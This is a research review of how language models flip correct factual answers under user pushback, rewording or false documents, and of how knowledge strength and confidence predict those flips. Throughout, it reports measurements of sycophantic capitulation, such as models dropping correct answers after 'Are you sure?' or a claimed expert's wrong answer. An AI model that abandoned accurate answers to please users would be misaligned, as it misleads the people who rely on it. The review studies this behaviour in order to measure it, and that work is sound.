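# How knowledge strength and model confidence predict factual answer flipping in language models

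## What an answer flip is and how flips are counted

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it learned from a very large collection of text. A model that answers a factual question correctly may give a different answer when someone rewords the question, objects to the answer, or shows it a text that contradicts the answer. An answer flip is a change in a model's answer to the same question, and the term usually refers to a change from correct to incorrect. Much of the research on flips is part of the study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when this makes their answers less accurate, but an answer can also flip when no user has expressed an opinion.

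A model asked which city hosted the 1912 Summer Olympics might correctly answer Stockholm. If another user asks "Where did the Summer Games of 1912 take place?" and the model replies "Helsinki", its earlier success depended on phrasing, because the rewording adds no information about the host city. The original user might instead respond "Are you sure?", which expresses doubt but offers no alternative, or "I'm fairly confident it was Helsinki", which gives the model a specific wrong name to repeat. That mistake is plausible because Helsinki hosted the Games in 1952. If the model is part of a search tool, the tool might also add a document to the prompt, and the document might state that the 1912 Games opened in Helsinki. A model may keep its answer after the paraphrase and the bare doubt but change it after the document, or fail in some other combination.

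Pushback is a user's objection to an answer, with or without a rival answer. "Are you sure?" and the claim about Helsinki are both examples. Models respond to these as different kinds of pressure, rather than as weaker and stronger forms of the same one. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged commercial models on moral vignettes, sometimes by asserting the opposite verdict and sometimes by only disputing the answer. Models that moved a lot under one assertion tended to move a lot under the others (average rank correlation 0.82), and the same was true of the polite disputes (0.88). But how much a model moved under assertions had almost no correlation with how much it moved under disputes (−0.01). GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 percentage points under a fairly confident opposing opinion and by 4.7 under "I don't think your answer is right", while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved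 more under the dispute than under the opinion.

Naming a rival answer also affects replies to questions with an answer key. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) added a target answer to an existing objection. The share of replies matching that target rose by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording. A flip rate pooled over objections that name an answer and objections that don't therefore depends heavily on the proportion of each.

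### Lost answers and corrected answers

The flip rate under a given challenge is a conditional share:

flip rate = (questions answered correctly at first and incorrectly after the challenge) ÷ (questions answered correctly at first)

The flip rate's denominator leaves out questions that the model initially got wrong. The correction rate is the share of those questions that the model then gets right. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and after "Are you sure?" it changes 21 of the 70 correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 6 of the other 30. Its flip rate is 30% and its correction rate is 20%. Accuracy falls from 70% to 55%. Counting every change between right and wrong gives 27%, which would be the same if the model had changed 6 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 21.

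Published benchmarks sometimes count changes towards the correct answer together with changes away from it. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark of medical and mathematical questions, calls the first "progressive sycophancy" and the second "regressive sycophancy", and its headline figure of about 58% includes both. According to *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025), most of those changes were progressive. *FIGS* (2026) replicated SycEval and found that 9 of 40 changes flagged as sycophantic by an automated grader were valid corrections.

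Flips can also be distinguished by what the user supplied. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines "unsupported yielding" as abandoning a correct answer after pushback that contains no new information, and "rational updating" as correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. A model that never changed its answers would avoid all unsupported yielding but would also never update rationally.

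Even a change in the right direction can come from deference. To distinguish deference from correction, Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems, where they could check whether a reply contained a new calculation. Under most of their polite challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new numerical work in 70% to 91% of replies, compared with 15% when no one objected, and the large majority of those recalculations ended in the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and when faced with an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Counting answer changes alone would therefore not separate Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's capitulation. Sonnet's good behaviour may not carry over to factual recall, since a model that has answered "Stockholm" has no calculation to redo.

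Some replies are neither a flip to a wrong answer nor a hold. For example, a model may apologise and withdraw Stockholm without naming another city. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, counted these replies separately as "abandons". Abandons made up 1.4% of challenged correct answers in one of their models and 8.2% in the other.

Grading can also introduce error. The reply "You're right, it wasn't Stockholm, it was Helsinki" abandons the correct answer, Stockholm, but a program that searches for that string will mark the reply correct. When Aamir and Bin Adil replaced string matching with a second language model that judged which answer the reply settled on, measured capitulation rose by about 18 points in one model and 24 in the other. Results also depend on which model does the grading. In the *FIGS* replication, one grader produced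 93 flags and another produced 40 on identical answers.

### The matched control

A flip rate is meant to measure the effect of a challenge, but some answers would have changed without one. Suppose the model is asked the Olympics question 20 separate times and names Stockholm in 14 replies and other cities in 6. If its first reply is Stockholm and its second is an independent draw, the second will be wrong 30% of the time even if nobody objects. A raw flip rate would include these changes even though the challenge didn't cause them.

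To isolate the effect of a challenge, a matched control replays the same conversation without it. In Huang and Zhang's version, the transcript contains the question, an answer the model has already given, one line of pushback, and a request for a final answer. The control deletes only the pushback. For each question, they compute the share of replays in which the model abandons its original answer, with and without the pushback. The effect of the pushback is the first share minus the second, averaged over questions.

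Having the earlier answer in the conversation makes a model less likely to change it. In Huang and Zhang's data, unchallenged answers changed less often than independent redraws would. But they can still change often, and the rate differs between models. On the hardest of the arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers with no pushback, while three other models changed between 0.0% and 1.1%. Comparing raw flip rates would have wrongly attributed this gap of about 25 points to the user's objection.

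The control is still necessary when the sampling temperature is zero, meaning the model always takes its most probable token. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) used this setting to test Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 200 trivia questions. The model answered 119 correctly, and Tran then continued the same 200 conversations with different follow-up messages.

| Follow-up message | Correct answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
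| --- | --- | --- |
| "Again, briefly" | 12 | 4 |
| Objection with no alternative | 71 | 12 |
| A wrong answer, stated plainly | 77 | 1 |
| Objection plus a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| Objection plus the right answer | 15 | 65 |

Even with no randomness in the sampling, the model lost 12 correct answers when asked to repeat itself ("Again, briefly"), because the extra message changes the text from which it continues. With that request as the control, the bare objection accounts for 59 of the 71 losses that followed it, or about half of the 119 correct answers, and the plainly stated wrong answer accounts for 65 of its 77. Tran traces at least 80% of the losses in the bottom row to the program that matches answers, rather than to real changes in the answers. An objection that included a wrong answer caused fewer losses than the wrong answer alone, which is hard to reconcile with any simple scale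 from gentle to forceful pushback.

Testing at zero temperature can also miss flips. Gupta and colleagues point out that if a model changes its answer in 20% of samples, its most probable reply is still to keep its answer, so the measured flip rate is 0% when only that reply is counted. They therefore drew 20 samples per question.

The same subtraction works for the other two challenges. For a paraphrase, the control is the original wording, asked again. For a false document, removing the document is probably too weak a control, because irrelevant text can also cause errors. Tran inserted single sentences, retrieved from real reference documents, that did not contain the answer. Depending on the model, this made up to 70% of previously correct answers incorrect. A better control for the false claim about Helsinki would be a document of similar length that makes no claim about the host city.

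### How often correct answers flip

The best-known early measurement is the FlipFlop experiment. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) put questions from seven classification tasks to ten models and followed each answer with one of five challenges. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. (A plain average over the ten models' published results gives slightly less, about 44% and 16 points.) The 46% includes changes to answers that were already wrong, so it is not a flip rate as defined above. GPT-4 changed 10.4% of its correct answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones, and every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its correct ones. This is a first hint that whether an answer survives a challenge depends partly on properties it had before the challenge.

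Small changes in wording had large effects in FlipFlop. "Are you sure?" changed 27.3% of answers, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57.3%. FlipFlop had no matched control, so these figures include answers that would also have changed after a neutral request to answer again.

PARROT, a benchmark published by Celebi and colleagues in 2025, asks 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once neutrally and once with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician who is confident in a wrong option. GPT-5 chose the expert's wrong option in 4% of cases and GPT-4 in 80%. These follow rates include questions on which the model had already picked the same wrong option under the neutral prompt, as GPT-5 had in 35 of its 47 follows. The published counts can also be used to calculate a flip rate, which is the share of correct answers under the neutral prompt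 that became wrong when the false claim was added. GPT-5 flipped on 10 of 1,201 correct answers (0.8%), and GPT-4 on 701 of 939 (75%). GPT-5 also corrected 14 of its 101 wrong answers, so it was slightly more accurate with the false claim than without it.

Newer models can still flip when the challenge is stronger than a one-line claim of expertise. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had each of seven models write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option. In a fresh session, the model answered the question and, if it was correct, then read the argument. Flip rates across 57 academic subjects ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.1 lost 23.4% of its correct answers, while a close relative lost under 1% in PARROT. Part of that difference may come from settings, since Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning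 modes, but an argument also seems to be more persuasive than a bare claim of authority.

The length of the argument made little difference on average, but telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the flip rate by 7.1 points. When the researchers exchanged arguments between models, which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and which model wrote the argument explained 12.0%. They did not test whether an argument for the right option would correct a wrong answer, so these results cover only flips from right answers to wrong ones.

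In September 2026, Aamir and Bin Adil measured how often pushback made models abandon correct answers and how often it made them correct wrong ones, using trivia questions that require recall. They tested two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, with four pushback lines that expressed doubt, claimed expertise, emotional upset or social consensus, without naming a rival answer. The models lost 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers and corrected 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. Tran's larger Qwen model corrected a similar share, 12 of 81, after a bare objection. Some asymmetry is inevitable because each question has many possible wrong answers and only one right one. But if one of these models is right about half the time on a set of questions, a user who asks it to double-check will lose roughly three correct answers for each one gained. Plain doubt was among the most effective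 lines against Qwen but among the least effective against Llama, for which the emotional appeal worked best.

Results for the newest commercial systems are just as uneven. GPT-6 Astra changed its first answer in 2 of 24,000 replays of Huang and Zhang's moral vignettes, and Claude Opus 5 did not move detectably when given an opposing opinion. Claude Sonnet 5, tested in the same way, moved 25.5 points with the control subtracted. The vignettes have no answer key, so these figures measure changes in answers, not losses in accuracy.

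All of these are averages over questions, so they don't show which answers flip. In *Who Flips?*, answers with more hedging words before the challenge were more likely to change after it. PARROT's follow rates for GPT-5 ranged from 0% in elementary mathematics to 9% in miscellaneous global facts. Both patterns would make sense if flips fell mostly on facts that a model has learned poorly, or on answers with a small truth margin (the log-probability of the true answer minus that of a given false one, before any pressure), but neither study measured how well a model had learned the facts. A certificate is a published claim that a model's flip rate stays below a stated bound on stated questions and challenges, and its issuer chooses the questions. If flips concentrate in poorly learned facts, a test set full of famous facts could produce a low average that is accurate for that set but almost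 useless for predicting flips on obscure questions.

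## How knowledge strength and confidence are defined and measured

Knowledge strength is how firmly a model has learned a fact, and confidence is how strongly it favors its answer when given a particular prompt. Knowledge strength stays the same throughout a conversation because a user's messages don't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Confidence depends on the prompt, so a model might give Stockholm a probability of 0.9 when a user asks where the 1912 Olympics were held, 0.7 when the user rewords the question, and 0.4 after the user asks, "Are you sure?"

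Researchers cannot measure knowledge strength directly in a large model, so they estimate it from how often a fact appears in the training data, how much public attention its subject gets, or how reliably the model recalls it over repeated attempts. Confidence is easier to observe, but the usual ways of measuring it often give different results.

### Counting a fact in the training data

The most direct estimate of knowledge strength is fact frequency, the number of training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted these documents using entity linking, which matches names in a text to specific people, places or things. They showed that accuracy rises with this count across several question sets, including TriviaQA, and for models as large as 176 billion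 parameters. The correlation alone could arise because often-mentioned facts are easier, but they also reported a causal link. Larger models learned more of the rare facts, though the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data.

Counting how often a fact appears requires access to the training data, which most commercial developers don't publish. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, therefore used OLMo-7B, an open model whose training corpus, Dolma, is also public. They asked the model about 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in each of 12 languages, and searched Dolma for documents containing both the subject and the answer as written in that language. After the model had trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens, the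 logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 documents to 100 is the same increase as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

A correlation this high almost certainly describes averages for groups of facts. In a single test the model either recalls a fact or doesn't, so a probability of recall has to come from averaging over a set of facts with similar frequencies, which hides the differences between them. Suppose a model recalls 60%, 75% and 90% of the facts in three successively higher frequency bands. The three averages lie on a straight line, but a guess that the model knows a particular fact from the lowest band would still be wrong 40% of the time.

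Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall fact by fact. For each language, they chose the document-count threshold that best separated recalled facts from the rest, and this rule classified between 60% and 84% of facts correctly. Their published counts, which exclude facts whose names are identical in two of the languages, allow a comparison with making the same guess for every fact. In English, OLMo recalled 747 of 914 facts, so always guessing "recalled" is right 81.7% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the frequency rule. In Arabic, the frequency rule classified one more of the 1,197 facts correctly than always guessing "not recalled". The largest gain was about five percentage points, in Spanish.

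Part of the 0.93 may also come from differences between languages, since the figure pools all 12. English facts are common in Dolma and OLMo recalls most of them, while Arabic versions of the same facts are rare and OLMo recalls few. The upward trend also appears within each language. Frequency can therefore separate facts into groups with different average recall, which is enough to report results by stratum, but in this model it predicts recall of individual facts poorly.

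Some facts were recalled despite low counts, including 330 in Russian that fell below the best threshold of 370 documents. Liu and colleagues attribute these mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. If so, counting only documents in the language of the question would underestimate knowledge strength. Many of the recalled facts involved relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent, so lucky guesses may explain some of them.

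String search can also miscount the passages about an entity. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the American football team "the Bills" or "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also returns passages about the city and the animal. To reduce both errors, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled entity mentions throughout English Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions, and trained 12 small models on the labelled text. More than 97% of the passages their method retrieved for an entity referred to it. As the number of retrieved passages grew, precision fell to 84% for a search on the exact official name and to 27% for one that ignored capitals and accepted aliases. The OLMo counts rely on string search, so they probably contain similar errors.

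Even an accurate count measures only co-occurrence, so it includes a document that mentions both France and Paris even if the document is about cooking and never states that Paris is the capital.

Gottesman and colleagues used their better counts to follow what their largest model learned during training, testing it every 20,000 steps. Frequent facts were more likely to be learned, but also more likely to be forgotten. Among facts whose subject and answer had appeared together more than 1,000 times, 5.2% went from correct to incorrect, while 8% of those with only 1 to 10 appearances went from incorrect to correct. They concluded that frequency alone does not determine learning and forgetting. When a fact appeared during training and how the text mentioned it also seemed to matter. Among very frequent facts, the model did better on those whose texts named both entities explicitly. These models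 had at most one billion parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial systems. Frequency alone is probably not decisive in larger models either, because facts also appear at different times and in different forms in their training.

### Popularity as a stand-in for frequency

When the training data is closed, researchers use public attention to the subject as a substitute measure. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, the best-known test set of this kind. Its roughly 14,000 questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts that links subjects to answers through relations, such as a film to its director. The researchers measured each subject's popularity by Wikipedia page views. Models struggled with less popular subjects, and retrieved documents helped most on those questions.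 The researchers then used popularity to decide whether the system should retrieve documents for a question or rely on the model's memory. This improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and made the system cheaper to run.

Page views are easy to collect for any model, open or closed, but they measure the popularity of a subject rather than of a particular fact about it. Questions about Marie Curie's birthplace (Warsaw) and her doctoral supervisor (Gabriel Lippmann) get the same page-view count, even though far more texts mention her birthplace. Gottesman and colleagues compared several predictors of their model's accuracy on PopQA and found that the number of passages mentioning the subject and answer together tracked accuracy better than page views or counts of either entity alone. The same ordering held for models that other groups had trained on much more than Wikipedia.

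Their results also show how much accuracy depends on the mix of questions. OLMo-1B, a smaller relative of the model that Liu and colleagues studied, answered 10.4% of all PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occur together. Its reported accuracy could therefore fall almost anywhere between those two figures, depending on which questions are chosen.

Studies that report results by "popularity" don't always measure the same thing. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) counts the Wikipedia language editions that have a page about an entity, while *COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts the entity's links to other entities in DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. Popularity measures can disagree. For example, a film that was briefly in the news can have many page views but few links. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language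 Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), found no agreed definition of rare knowledge. It treats low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as rare, because language, culture, specialist field and date also affect how rarity shows up in a model.

Questions about obscure subjects may also be inherently harder, whichever count a study uses. Zong and colleagues controlled for this by writing one question that fits two entities of the same type, one well connected in DBpedia and one barely connected. For example, the same question about when a university was founded might apply to two universities, with different answers. Across 283,455 such pairs, every model they tested was less accurate and less certain on the rarer entity. With a few worked examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 61.0% for Llama-3 8B and from 93.9% to 86.5% for GPT-4o.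 The questions were multiple-choice with four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%, and the gap in recall is probably wider than the gap in accuracy.

### Repeated recall, and how it overlaps with confidence

Researchers can also estimate knowledge strength without outside data by asking the model about a fact many times and recording how often it answers correctly. In a 2024 study of how models learn new facts, Gekhman and colleagues used this approach to define four categories. They put each question to the model with several different sets of worked examples. A fact was "highly known" if the model's most probable answer was correct every time, and "maybe known" if it was correct only some of the time. If the most probable answer was never correct but random sampling sometimes produced the right one, the fact was "weakly known". If the model never produced the right answer,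 the fact was "unknown".

Repeated recall tests the model itself, so it picks up facts learned through another language or through phrases that a search program would miss. But it is hard to separate from self-consistency, a measure of confidence, because the two differ only when the model's most frequent answer is wrong. The model in the earlier example named Stockholm in 14 of 20 replies, so its recall and self-consistency are both 70%. If it had instead named Helsinki 14 times, Stockholm 4 times and other cities twice, self-consistency would still be 70% but recall would be 20%.

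Recall and self-consistency are hard to separate in research on flips, because the flip rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly at first. For most of those questions, the model's most frequent answer is the correct one, so the two measures would be equal. If a study found that answers flip more often on poorly recalled facts, it could attribute the result equally well to weak knowledge or low confidence. Varying the prompt for one measure and keeping it fixed for the other helps separate them. Recall across rewordings, languages or sets of examples depends less on any one prompt, as does neighbour consistency, which tests whether the model also answers questions about closely related facts.

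Sampling error also limits precision. If the true recall rate is 70%, the share measured from 20 samples will often fall between 50% and 90%. Twenty samples are therefore enough to sort facts into three or four broad groups, but not to rank them finely.

### Token probability, self-consistency and stated confidence

Token probability is the cheapest measure of confidence when the tester has access to it. The tester combines the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer. Ni and colleagues take their average:

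confidence = (P(token 1) + P(token 2 | token 1) + … + P(token T | all earlier tokens)) ÷ T

The average token probability can differ a lot from the probability of producing the whole answer. Suppose a model splits "Stockholm" into "Stock" and "holm". It gives "Stock" a probability of 0.60, and "holm" a probability of 0.99 once "Stock" is in place. The average is about 0.80, but the probability of writing the full name is 0.60 × 0.99, or about 0.59. Long names have more of these highly predictable later tokens, so averaging tends to make them look more certain. Synonyms cause the opposite error, because a model that divides its probability between "United Kingdom", "UK" and "Britain" looks unsure of the answer even though it is unsure only of the wording.

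Self-consistency avoids both problems because it compares finished answers. It works with any closed model, since it only requires asking the same question repeatedly. However, each extra sample costs money, and a person or program has to judge whether differently worded replies agree. Ni and colleagues drew ten extra replies per question and used another language model to compare them. They could afford only three for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), so its consistency score can take very few values.

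To measure stated confidence, the tester asks the model how sure it is, or whether it can answer correctly. This works with any chat interface and needs only one more reply. But the model's statement is also generated text, and it may not match the probabilities behind the answer.

Providers of closed models can withhold token probabilities, so researchers sometimes have to rely on the confidence a model states. Ni and colleagues could read token probabilities from ChatGPT. Zong and colleagues used token probabilities for open models and stated uncertainty for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so they did not compare levels of uncertainty between the two groups.

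Ni and colleagues compared all three measures on questions about film directors, song performers and basketball players' birthplaces, using up to six models. The results below are averages over the three sets of questions.

| Measure | Average confidence in wrong answers | Calibration error | Answers correctly sorted into right and wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 0.77 | 0.36 | 77.1% |
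| Self-consistency | 0.32 | 0.15 | 76.7% |
| Stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.37 | 62.9% |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy, so a model that is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.9 has a gap of 0.3 at that confidence level. Self-consistency has much lower calibration error than token probability, but the two sort right answers from wrong ones equally well. Rescaling the token probabilities to match observed accuracy cut calibration error from 0.36 to 0.04 but did not change the share of correctly sorted answers, because it left their order unchanged. A study of flips depends mainly on that order, so poor calibration matters less there. Stated confidence did worst at sorting, although in this version the model could only judge whether it was able to answer, which is a coarser signal than a percentage.

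### The Factual Robustness Score

Another way to test how firmly a model prefers an answer is to raise the sampling temperature, which evens out the token probabilities so that less likely tokens appear more often. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, collected 1,000 questions per dataset that each of five models answered correctly at temperature zero. They then raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2, with ten samples per question at each step. The breaking temperature, t_b, is the first at which fewer than half the samples are correct.

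They combined this with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Entropy H is −Σ p log₁₀ p, calculated over the ten most probable tokens and averaged over the answer. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when all ten are equally likely. The two quantities give the Factual Robustness Score:

f = (1 − H)^d × (t_b + 1) − H ÷ (t_b + 1)

score = (f + 1) ÷ (f + 2)

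The exponent d sets how heavily uncertainty counts, and the basic version uses d = 1. An answer with an entropy of 0.2 that breaks at a temperature of 1.0 has f = 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 ÷ 2 = 1.5, and so a score of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.71. Average scores ranged from 0.76 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.94 for Qwen2.5-14B, with GPT-4o mini at 0.92. Larger models did not always score higher, since Qwen2.5-3B (0.86) beat Llama-3.1-8B (0.81). Answers that were numbers or places tended to be more stable than names of people, perhaps because names take more tokens and an error can occur at each one.

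For the stronger models, the average score mostly reflects how many answers never broke at any temperature tested, rather than finer differences between answers. An answer that never breaks automatically scores 1, while one that breaks scores at most 0.80, even if it has zero entropy and breaks only at the highest temperature. An average of 0.94 is therefore possible only if at least two thirds of the answers never broke.

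Fastowski and colleagues present the score as a measure of how robustly a model stores a fact, partly because entropy and breaking temperature correlate only moderately (−0.48 on average, and −0.24 for GPT-4o mini). In the terms used here, the score measures confidence, because temperature acts on the probabilities the model has already computed for one prompt. For a one-token answer, those probabilities determine both the entropy and the temperature at which the answer should break. The test also involves no rewording of the prompt and no data on what the model saw in training.

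The Factual Robustness Score can also rank answers differently from the truth margin. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 and a single rival 0.4. Raising the temperature brings the two closer together, but the true answer always keeps more than half, so with enough samples it never breaks. If the other 0.4 is instead split equally among four rivals, the true answer's share falls to about 47% at a temperature of 1.4, and it breaks. The score is therefore higher in the first case, even though the truth margin against the strongest rival is smaller, at log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4, compared with log(0.6 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.8. If a user objects and names that rival, a smaller shift in the model's probabilities would be enough to flip the answer with the higher score.

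### When knowledge and confidence come apart

More training on a fact usually raises the model's confidence in it, but confidence also depends on competing answers. The invented examples below show the four possible combinations of high or low knowledge strength and high or low confidence.

| Knowledge strength | Confidence | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | High | Asked for the capital of France, the model answers Paris and gives other cities almost no probability. |
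| Strong | Low | A small model answers that Australia's capital is Canberra, a fact in countless documents, but gives Sydney nearly as much probability. |
| Weak | High | Only a dozen training documents mention a remote lake, but all of them place it in the same province, and the model names that province every time. |
| Weak | Low | Asked where a little-known footballer was born, the model names a different town in almost every sample. |

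The lake and Canberra examples help separate knowledge strength from confidence, because the answer about the lake should flip more easily if only knowledge strength matters, while the answer about Canberra should flip more easily if only confidence matters.

Neither quantity shows whether an answer is correct. Zong and colleagues use a different four-way scheme, based on certainty and correctness. They classify a certain and correct answer, such as Paris, as robust knowledge, and an uncertain and incorrect one, such as a wrong town for the footballer, as missing knowledge. An uncertain but correct answer could reflect a vague memory, as with Canberra, or a clue in the question, as in their example of asking where the Sydney O-Class Tram operated, with Sydney among the options. A certain but incorrect answer could come from a false memory or misleading options.

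For each question, they measure the model's uncertainty about a statement of the correct answer, without showing the other options. In this last case, "certain but incorrect" therefore means that the model treats the true statement as plausible but still picks another option, whereas in most studies it would mean that the model is confident in its wrong answer.

For the two mixed cases, Zong and colleagues added a second round. They turned the four options into separate statements, asked the model to judge each as true or false, and gave credit only if it judged all four correctly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 79.9% on the well-connected entities and from 86.5% to 55.9% on the rare ones. GPT-4o mini ended at 38.3% on the rare ones. Judging four statements correctly is harder than choosing one option, so the second round would lower scores even for fairly solid knowledge. But the two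 entities in each pair share a question, so the harder format alone is less likely to explain why GPT-4o's accuracy fell 31 points on the rare entities and only 14 on the well-connected ones. Many of the correct first choices about rare entities did not rest on knowledge that the model could apply to the same fact in another format.

Confident mistakes about familiar subjects are a separate problem. Henry Selick directed *The Nightmare Before Christmas*, but Tim Burton, who produced it, is better known, and his name appears with the title far more often. A model that answers "Tim Burton" with high confidence when asked who directed the film has learned a strong association and applied it to the wrong relation. Page views for the film would place this question among the well-known ones, but the flip rate would exclude it because the first answer is wrong.

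Ni and colleagues looked for this pattern in the answers that models got wrong. Depending on the set of questions, roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers named an entity more popular than the correct one, and 20% to 40% named one that appears more often with the subject. The tendency was strongest for basketball players' birthplaces, where the model was least accurate and repeatedly gave the same few big cities. For films, however, the typical wrong director was less popular than the real one, with pages in a median of 5 Wikipedia editions, compared with 21 for the real director.

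Among these wrong answers, ChatGPT was more confident about films and songs when its answer often appeared with the subject. With the other popularity measures held fixed, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, but only 0.04 for birthplaces, where players and cities seldom appear together in Wikipedia. For films and songs, high confidence can therefore come from the answer and subject often appearing together, as well as from a correct memory.

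The same study provides the best evidence here that frequency and confidence carry different information. Ni and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones, first using token probability alone, then adding the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both the subject and the model's answer. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the classifier ranked the right one higher 84% of the time using token probability alone and 88% of the time with the document counts added. The share of answers it classified correctly rose from 77.1% to 82.6%, with nearly all of that gain coming from films and songs. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced the document counts with the model's own estimates of popularity, which a tester can obtain for any closed model. These figures don't measure whether an answer survives a challenge, but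 they do mean that a study that records only confidence will miss information that frequency would add.

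## Why a weakly preferred answer should flip more easily

Suppose two models both answer "Stockholm" to the question about the 1912 Olympics. The first gives Stockholm nine times the probability of Helsinki, and the second gives it only 1.5 times the probability. A user then says the host was Helsinki, which triples the probability of Helsinki relative to Stockholm in both models. The first model still prefers Stockholm by three to one, but the second now prefers Helsinki by two to one.

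De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, turn this argument into a condition for a flip. The truth margin before any challenge is

S₀ = log P(true) − log P(false)

A challenge changes the margin to a new value, S_t. The shift is ΔS = S_t − S₀, which is negative when the model moves towards the false answer. The push is the size of that movement, −ΔS, and a correct answer flips when the push is larger than the margin:

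−ΔS > S₀

The logarithms are natural, so a margin of 1 means the true answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the false one, and a push of 1 divides that ratio by about 2.7.

| Probability of the true and the false answer | Truth margin | After a push of 1 | After a push of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.41 | −0.59 (flips) | −2.59 (flips) |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.20 (holds) | −0.80 (flips) |
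| 0.999 and 0.001 | 6.91 | 5.91 (holds) | 3.91 (holds) |

Each margin compares the true answer with one wrong answer. A model might have a margin of 5 over Oslo but only 1 over Helsinki, so a user who suggests Helsinki needs a much smaller push to change its answer. An experiment in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) fits this prediction. The researchers sampled each model's answers to ten-option questions 50 or 100 times, then showed it four of the options and, after it had chosen one, suggested a fifth. Models generally switched more often when the fifth option was their most frequent wrong answer in the earlier samples than when it was a random wrong answer. The comparison is imperfect because the four initial options also differed and the researchers counted switches from wrong first answers too.

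### Flip rates under thirteen manipulations

De Marez and colleagues measured margins and pushes in 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Their questions came from PlausibleQA, a dataset that supplies plausible wrong answers for each question. They paired each correct answer with each of five wrong ones and showed the model the question with just those two options. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the margins to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

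They kept a pair only if the model preferred the true answer under a neutral prompt, and kept a question only if the model answered it correctly at least once in 20 free-form attempts. The models knew most of the remaining questions well, with a median of 19 correct attempts out of 20, and only 6.6% of the questions were answered correctly just once. The results therefore mostly concern facts the models recalled reliably, so they can't show whether poorly learned facts flip more.

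The researchers then added one of 13 manipulations to the prompt. Eight endorsed the wrong answer. The other five were controls that endorsed no answer. In four of these, the user claimed to be a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor. In the fifth, the user offered a reward without saying which answer would earn it.

| Text added to the question | Flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| An expert endorses the wrong answer | 0.55 |
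| The user is very sure of the wrong answer | 0.47 |
| A random person endorses it | 0.46 |
| The user is fairly sure of it | 0.34 |
| The user offers a reward for it | 0.33 |
| The user is fairly unsure of it | 0.24 |
| The majority endorses it | 0.21 |
| The user is very unsure of it | 0.17 |
| Controls that endorse no answer | under 0.01 |

Each model was given the same questions under all 13 manipulations, so its margins were the same in every row, and the differences between rows come from the manipulations. The manipulations also ranked similarly across models, with a median correlation of 0.93 between each model's ranking and the overall ranking.

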